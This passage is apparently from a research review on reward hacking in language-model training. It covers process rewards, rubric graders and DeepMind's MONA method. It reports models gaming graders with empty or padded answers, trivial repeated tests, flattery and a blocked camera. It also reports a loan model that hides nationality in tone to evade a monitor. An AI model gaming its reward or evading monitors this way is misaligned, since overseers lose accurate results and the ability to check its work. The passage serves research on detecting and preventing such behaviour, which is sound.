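The two scorers performed almost equally well when used to choose among eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% for the one trained on human labels and 60.1% for the other. They behaved very differently when used as rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three models for up to 532 iterations, with three runs for each combination of model and reward.

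| Model in training | Scorer trained on human labels | Scorer trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking within 50 iterations | No hacking observed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred iterations | No hacking observed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking at about iteration 30 | Hacking at about iteration 100 |

With the scorer trained on human labels, every model ended up writing empty or very short responses, which earned a reward of about 0.65. Under the minimum rule, a full attempt with one doubtful step can easily earn less. With the other scorer, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it received a score of 0.99 for explaining that the equation has two cases and writing them down.

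These results weaken the claim by Cheng and colleagues, as Gadetsky and colleagues report it, that hacking is inevitable when step scores are the only reward. Two of the three models finished training without hacking, but the runs were short, so it might have appeared with more training.

Step scores also helped when hacking did not appear. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training with the label-free scorer, compared with 43.2% after training on final answers alone. Adding a check on final answers for 10% of the data did not prevent hacking with the scorer trained on human labels, and in one comparison hacking began earlier.

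To find out why the scorers differed, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third one by supervised learning on labels from the label-free scorer. A model trained against this third scorer wrote its whole solution as one long step instead of giving empty responses. The cause therefore seems to lie in the pattern of the labels more than in how the scorer learned from them, although the researchers have not identified the pattern. In their printed example, the long step contains a correct solution, so the model manipulated the step count, but the example does not meet the definition of reward hacking.

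### Comparing steps across attempts

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tried to limit hacking by restricting when step scores apply and measuring them relative to other attempts. They started from a gap in GRPO, which gets no signal from the rewards when every attempt in a group fails. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened on 45.6% of problems in one mathematics dataset before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data.

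VeriGate uses the final-answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It turns to step scores only when every answer is wrong. It then credits step j with the sum of the scores from that step onwards,

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where S is the number of steps. Finally, it subtracts the average of all such sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation σ.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that this removes one route to hacking. Suppose the model picks up a habit that changes every sum c for a given problem to ac + b, with a above zero. The average c̄ becomes ac̄ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the result is

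(ac + b − ac̄ − b) / (aσ) = (c − c̄) / σ

which is the same as before. A habit that multiplies every step score in the group by the same factor therefore earns nothing. Adding the same amount to every step score does not cancel in this way, because it raises a step's sum by more when more steps follow it.

The guarantee covers only changes that affect every sum in the group in the same way. Training can still reinforce a habit that appears in only some attempts. Padding is an example, because c is a sum. If a group contains the original four-step solution and its padded version, the average sum is about 3.5. The faulty step in the padded version has a sum of 5.6, so training makes it more likely. No step in the original has a sum above 2.9, so training makes all of them less likely, including the three good ones.

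GRPO also subtracts the average when each attempt has only one score, so this centring alone cannot explain an advantage over whole-response scores. The experiments suggest that restricting when step scores are used, which the researchers call a gate, matters more. The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks.

| How step scores enter the reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
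|---|---|---|
| As a product for the whole response | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| As VeriGate's relative step credit | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Training on final answers alone gave 24.8%. Both uses of step scores did worse than this without the gate and better with it, and the two gated versions differed by only about one point. A model with 7 billion parameters lost much less from the ungated product, averaging 40.9% against 42.0% for final answers alone.

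For further evidence of hacking, Agrawal and colleagues graded responses to difficult problems with a second process reward model that was not used in training. Responses from the model trained on the product scored 0.51 on the training scorer and 0.03 on the independent one. With VeriGate, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14. The gap between the product-trained model's two scores shows that it exploited the scorer it trained on. It is less clear whether VeriGate improved the reasoning, because only 1.6% of its answers to these problems were correct, compared with 1.7% for the product.

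### Partial credit for each test

These comparisons change both the grader and the reward's level of detail, since a process reward model replaces or supplements a check on the answer. An appendix to Wong and colleagues' work comes closer to a fair test because it keeps the same exploitable grader and makes its reward more detailed.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on medium and hard programming problems and could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. One version of the reward gave full marks for passing every test and nothing otherwise. The other gave marks in proportion to the number of tests passed. With ten tests, for example, the second reward could take 11 values instead of two, which raises the maximum information in each result from 1 bit to about 3.5 bits.

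Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds, so they could have missed a small real delay. The final level of hacking was almost the same, and models trained with partial credit performed slightly better at the end.

Partial credit delayed frequent hacking because models took longer to reach it after their first hack, not because they discovered the exploit later. The first 50 hacks received smaller advantages under partial credit, probably because honest attempts earned more, which raised the average that each hack was compared with.

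The three-program example shows the same effect. Suppose the honest failure passes half the tests and now earns 0.5 instead of 0. The mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.595. The exploit's update falls from 0.0075 to about 0.004, and the correct program's update falls from 0.165 to about 0.06. Partial credit narrows the exploit's lead over a failed attempt but not over a correct one, so the exploit still has the highest reward and training still ends with it.

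This test covers only one environment and one kind of detail. Both rewards are a single number for the whole program, and neither shows where a mistake is. Within those limits, the test is evidence that finer rewards don't prevent hacking when an exploit can earn all the partial credit at once.

### How much data outcome rewards need

Step rewards might still be necessary for a different reason, if learning from outcomes required far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that in theory it need not. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each past attempt and fits a step-by-step reward function to those totals. For any policy π, the error in its estimated return is, up to a constant, at most

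H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Four times as much data halves the bound.

The coverage ratio C is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often π takes an action in a situation to how often the data contain that action there. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback used a ratio for entire attempts, which can be much larger. For example, if each attempt in the data consists of 20 random choices between two options, a particular sequence of choices appears about once in a million attempts. If π always makes that sequence of choices, the ratio for whole attempts is about a million, while the ratio for single steps is only 2, provided earlier choices do not affect later situations.

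Language models benefit less from this than the example suggests. If the situation is defined as all the text so far, then at the last token it identifies almost the entire response, and the two ratios become equal. A shorter description of the situation could restore the difference between them.

The theorem does not settle whether step rewards reduce hacking, because hacking comes from incorrect feedback and the theorem assumes that the recorded totals are the true reward. It bounds how much data a learner needs under that assumption. The bound also depends on how well the data covers the trained model's behavior. If an exploit makes up 1% of the data and the trained model uses it 65% of the time, the coverage ratio is at least 65. If the exploit is absent from the data, the bound is infinite.

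Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. When only a model's final answer is checked, this function measures how much each step changes the chance of success. Rewarding the chance of success itself, rather than the change in it, can produce a worse policy.

Suppose a reference model has a 30% chance of finishing a program correctly from the start, 60% after a good plan and 90% after a correct loop. A final line then completes the program. If each step's score is the chance of success after it, the three steps score 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 2.5, and three idle comments before the final line would each add another 0.9. If the score is instead the change in that chance, the steps score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and an idle comment adds zero.

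The bicycle theorem also applies here, with the chance of success as the potential. The changes in that chance always add up to the final result minus the starting chance, so the model can't gain by padding. In practice, a learned scorer has to estimate the chances. Its errors at intermediate steps cancel out of the total if developers take the final value from a real check. But if the scorer also judges the finished answer, the model can still gain by making a wrong answer look right.

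### Marking parts of an answer

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps, but a long answer to an open question may have several kinds of fault at once, such as a false sentence, an irrelevant paragraph and an omission. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that people cannot reliably compare the overall quality of answers with different mixtures of faults. They propose asking people to identify the location and type of each fault, and building rewards from those labels.

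Such feedback identifies which part of an output is wrong. If one sentence in five is false, a low overall score reduces the probability of all five, while a mark on the false sentence can leave the other four alone. Such feedback can also help reviewers notice errors they would otherwise miss, which makes the grading more accurate as well as more detailed.

How developers combine the marks still matters. If the model loses a point for each marked error and gains nothing for useful content, the highest-scoring answer makes no claims, like the empty solutions to the mathematics problems. If it gains a point for each sentence without an error, the highest-scoring answer is full of safe, trivial sentences. A reward for completeness would counter the first problem, unless the model could earn it by mentioning every topic superficially.

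### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual reward as a weighted sum of a grader's scores on each criterion. The grader checks many details, but the model usually receives only the total.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies flattery, self-praise and wordiness as typical exploits. These exploits are harder to detect than a program's rewriting of its tests, because no rule separates them cleanly from good writing. The paper introduces a testbed that gives the grader a chosen bias, so researchers can study how that bias leads to hacking.

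Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models that were more capable than the graders, and not used in training, scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

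Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones, judged by the panel's majority vote. The stronger grader's rates were 4.8% and 5.5%. Training widened the gap, and the weak grader then gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the stronger one. Testing the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore understated how much the model could exploit it.

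To measure what the model had just learned, the researchers checked every 25 iterations for criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. The main measure, the exploitation rate, is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
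| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most newly gained credit was eventually undeserved. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on medical questions.

Part of the rise could be an artifact of the measure. When genuine improvement slows, fewer deserved credits appear, so errors make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays constant. Scores on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, are independent evidence of harm. Under the weak grader, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger grader, it was still rising at the last check, when it reached 0.316.

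Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by naming a drug but omitting the dose. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the exact claim. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, though the stronger grader made mistakes less often.

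More precise criteria might reduce some of these errors. Splitting "names the drug and gives the dose" into two criteria would prevent an answer that does only one from earning credit for both. A grader could still infer a dose that the answer never stated.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They gave the rubric to the model being trained, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much the model's probability of producing those answers fell once the rubric was hidden. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, although the training reward showed no sign of a problem.

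A remedy can also appear to reduce hacking only because it slows learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by tracking both the full rubric reward on the training tasks and a stronger judge's scores. If a remedy narrows the gap between the two judges but also leaves the reward much lower, the model may have had too little effective training to find the exploits.

Even when grading is accurate, the rubric may not describe a good answer. With the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that require an answer to include something. Its answers had become worse in factual accuracy, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

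Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so an answer could score higher by including more material. A false or irrelevant addition did not lower the score unless a criterion was worded to forbid it. Mahmoud and colleagues link the lower quality to longer answers with more claims, but their evidence is a correlation. None of their main runs used a single overall score as the reward, so the results do not show whether a rubric is easier or harder to hack than a general judgement.

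Shan and Shao treat each rubric as one of many possible descriptions of a good answer to the same question, and reward hacking as overfitting to that one rubric. On this view, varying the criteria during training should help, because a trick that satisfies one rubric may fail another. Varying them would help less with the decline in accuracy and conciseness if every version of the rubric rewarded additional content and none penalised errors.

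## Approving each step without rewarding later results

A model scored at every step can still learn to exploit its grader if training also credits each step with later rewards. VeriGate, for example, scores steps individually but credits each one with all the later scores in the attempt. How often a model gets feedback is a separate choice from which results count toward each step's credit, and several safety proposals change only the latter.

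### A two-step exploit

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step i with the discounted sum

G_i = r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T

where r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step and γ is the discount factor. Myopic training credits the step with r_i alone, which is the same as setting γ to zero.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a median function and then a program that passes them. A grader scores the tests immediately, and the model later receives a reward equal to the fraction of tests its program passes. Thorough tests score 0.1, and the model's best program passes 70% of them. The model could instead write the same trivial test ten times, checking that the median of a list containing only 5 is 5. These tests score 0, but a program that returns the first element of any list passes all of them.

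| Tests the model writes | Immediate score | Program's later score | Sum without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| One trivial test, repeated | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the model initially writes trivial tests 10% of the time, the earlier formula p(r − r̄) gives an update for trivial tests of +0.018 when the reward is the sum and −0.009 when it is the immediate score. The feedback arrives at the same times in both cases. Discounting weakens the incentive to write trivial tests, but they still receive a higher total reward whenever γ is above one third.

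Myopic training can still teach the model to program, because the program has its own reward. Given thorough tests, an honest program scores better than one that returns the first element. But the example depends on a grader that scores thorough tests higher than less thorough ones. If both earned 0.1, myopic training would not steer the model toward either.

### From approval-directed agents to process-based supervision

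Paul Christiano described an early version of the idea in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital. He imagines a person called Hugh who oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

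The weaker of the two therefore limits how good the decisions can be. Christiano replies that Arthur only has to predict the ratings, so the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than a real person could. The imagined Hugh can also use computers and assistants, or rate small internal choices, such as which line of play to examine next. Christiano also expects errors to do less damage than they would in an agent that pursues a goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

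The rating scale still affects which action the agent chooses. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate a fatal crossing at −1,000, the expected rating of driving falls to about −9, and Arthur stays put. Hugh could also give high ratings only to actions that are sensible given what Arthur knows.

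In *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought made a similar proposal for whole systems. A process-based business adviser, for example, would imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges good in advance, rather than learn from the returns its own decisions produced. Ought argued that this would let developers train systems for tasks whose results take decades to appear, and would leave no outcome measure to game. It also warned that developers would feel pressure to abandon the approach, because training all the components together to raise one overall metric almost always improves that metric. The components then lose the separate roles that people could understand.

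In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes analyses a version of process-based supervision from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. In this version, the AI may think for hours in a sealed environment, in ways people do not understand, and then propose one action, such as sending an email. Auditors rate a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking since the previous action. The training signal therefore does not depend on what the action causes in the outside world.

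Byrnes agrees that this solves a narrow but real problem. An AI trained on outcomes might gain a little unauthorised influence, get better results because of it, and so be reinforced for behaviour that nobody noticed. Training on audits gives no reward for that influence, though the AI still learns to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes accepts Karnofsky's argument that this habit alone would not lead to catastrophe.

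Byrnes is less convinced that the method prevents goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training signal but differs from the intended goal in new situations. An AI needs expectations about the future to predict what auditors will approve, so it may develop preferences about the future too. Those preferences would usually help it in the next audit, so training would reinforce them. They might conflict with the auditors' wishes only in an unfamiliar situation, where correction could come too late. He assumes an AI that learns to plan through reinforcement learning, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

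### How MONA trains a model

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method along these lines at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Its target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a high return depends on at least two steps that would not be enough separately. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model attempts the whole task, and the developers record each step.
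2. An overseer rates how useful each step looks for the rest of the task, without using what actually happened afterwards.
3. The developers add this approval to any immediate reward for the step, and split the attempt into one-step episodes.
4. An ordinary policy gradient method trains the model on each episode separately.

Step i therefore receives the credit

r_i = r_i^I + r_i^A

where r_i^I is the immediate reward and r_i^A is the approval. The model can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's judgement of each step. The overseer may be a person, a reward model or another AI system.

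Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show which incentives MONA removes. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can change that thing and, through that change, affect a reward the agent receives credit for. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the current state, its reward and its approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

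Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour, because a step that looks useful for an innocent reason might also happen to set up an exploit. Looking further ahead can also lower the total reward. In one decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Programming, loans and a blocked camera

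The programming experiment resembles the two-step example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program. A fixed language model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning, used the same rewards but also counted the program's score toward the reward for writing the tests.

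After about 500 training steps, the baseline model was writing trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The baseline model had a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on held-out tests.

The length penalty probably made the exploit more attractive. It typically subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0 points from a program's score, while passing every test earned 1 point. Easy tests helped the model pass and let it write less code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had also instructed the model to act as a bad programmer, so the experiment does not show how often a normal coding model would learn this exploit.

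In the loan experiment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised references to nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

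The baseline model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but questioned those of an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them. The baseline model still hid the information in its tone. The monitor therefore seems to have had little effect, and the methods differed mainly in whether the rewrite received credit for the later decision.

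The third environment is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. For example, pushing in one box in 6 moves earns 0.94, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 15 moves earns 1.85. The intended reward counts the second box as −1 instead of +1, so the exploit's true score is −0.15.

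Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates for the grid from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The table uses these rates, which come from neural-network agents.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Trivial tests, higher measured reward, worse results on held-out tests | Varied tests, lower measured reward, better results on held-out tests |
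| Loans | Score above 0.4, decisions depend on nationality | Score about 0.4, decisions do not depend on nationality |
| Grid | 91.5% exploit, 7.7% intended behaviour | 0% exploit, 99.9% intended behaviour |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had avoided the exploit on the grid only because the agent never discovered it. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the behaviour away, so it had changed the agent's incentive as well as its exploration.

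In the grid experiment, however, MONA's approval came from an unusually good overseer, a policy that already did the task as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent performed the intended behaviour less consistently, although planning several steps ahead could restore good performance without the exploit.

In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. They tried collusion but settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA, so the environment could not test the method.

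### Learning the approval from data

Real overseers will not have a perfect policy to consult. Heath replaced the ideal approval on the grid with two classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the probability that a step led to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it led to the exploit. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

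This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has few opportunities to exploit it, as Heath points out, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the exploit back.

### Forecasts that favour the exploit

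The argument for MONA also requires that the approval not depend on what the step led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested a violation of this condition in the loan environment. They replaced the rating of each rewrite with a loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of the rewrite, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

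Whether forecasts avoid this problem depends on what they predict. In the two-step example, an accurate forecast of the program's test score would be 1.0 after trivial tests and 0.7 after thorough ones. If the overseer used that forecast as the approval, training would favour trivial tests even though nobody had observed an outcome. This would still happen if the forecaster assumed that an honest programmer would finish the job, because an honest program also passes trivial tests. A forecast of the program's score on tests written by someone else would favour writing thorough tests.

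Farquhar and colleagues raise the same concern about prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a rewrite would predict a high reward, and an overseer relying on the market would approve the rewrite without knowing why the prediction was high. A published forecast could also influence the result, as in the earlier stock-price example.

The researchers rank forms of approval by safety. The safest and most restrictive form bases approval on whether the action would help the overseer complete the task personally. The least safe plays out the whole attempt and uses the real final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers think developers should often ask the overseer how useful an action looks if the AI carries on from it, without showing the overseer what the AI does next.

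A theorem in the MONA paper shows that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA also finds a policy with the highest possible reward. The choice of forecast therefore matters, because this result is reassuring only if the reward is right. The highest-scoring policy under a flawed reward may be the exploit.

If developers trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the best final results, they would also be selecting for outcomes, through the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

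### Exploits within one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that succeed in a single step, such as flattery in one reply. In the programming experiment, a program could list the expected answer to each test and be rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are often easier to detect than plans that span several steps, but they present this as a practical judgement. They advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

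Approving each step limits how much work a model can do between evaluations. An overseer may be able to check a ten-line function but miss a harmful change in a 3,000-line submission. If the whole submission counted as one step, myopic training could reinforce the entire exploit. Karnofsky's version has a similar weakness, because the model can think privately for hours before making a single proposal.

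Developers can also credit each step for results within a fixed number of later steps, which lets the model learn longer plans. On the grid, a longer horizon improved performance but made the exploit more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began to hack only at longer horizons. Developers do not know how many steps an undiscovered exploit requires, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

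### Good steps that the overseer rejects

This restriction can block good ideas as well as exploits. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to leading players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Training on their initial judgement would have discouraged the move.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how often unusual, high-scoring steps are really good. Suppose the step an overseer would approve has a true value of 0.6. An unusual alternative scores higher on the flawed reward, but its true value is either 0.9 or 0.1. If a share q of such alternatives are worth 0.9, their average true value is 0.1 + 0.8q, which exceeds 0.6 only when q is above 62.5%. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins more often is better. For a task with a poor measure of success, q could be much lower.

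Byrnes expects the loss to be severe for advanced AI, and to affect ordinary steps as well as brilliant moves. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier about the temperature used to treat its bolts. The auditor would have to pick out this useful question from perhaps a million that sound just as reasonable, which requires much of the knowledge the AI gained while working on the project. A thorough audit might mean repeating much of that work.

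Requests for information are especially hard to judge. If the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard, the auditor can't easily tell whether it is unsure about the rules or already knows them and has learned that auditors like such requests. Training therefore favours questions that seem likely to help the AI, which may not be the ones that would actually help it.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. They also prove that if the approval for each step is the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, MONA does at least as well as the expert on that reward, so it can improve on imitation, which at best matches the expert. The overseer can also consult prediction markets or commission whole research projects, because ratings used in training don't have to arrive in real time. That would help with Byrnes's aeroplane if the forecasters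 had access to the project's history, but the more history they had to understand, the more work it would take.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring first, not MONA, for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they considered limited and usually correctable. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers could not trust a monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against such a monitor can teach a model to evade it, as the loan experiment showed.
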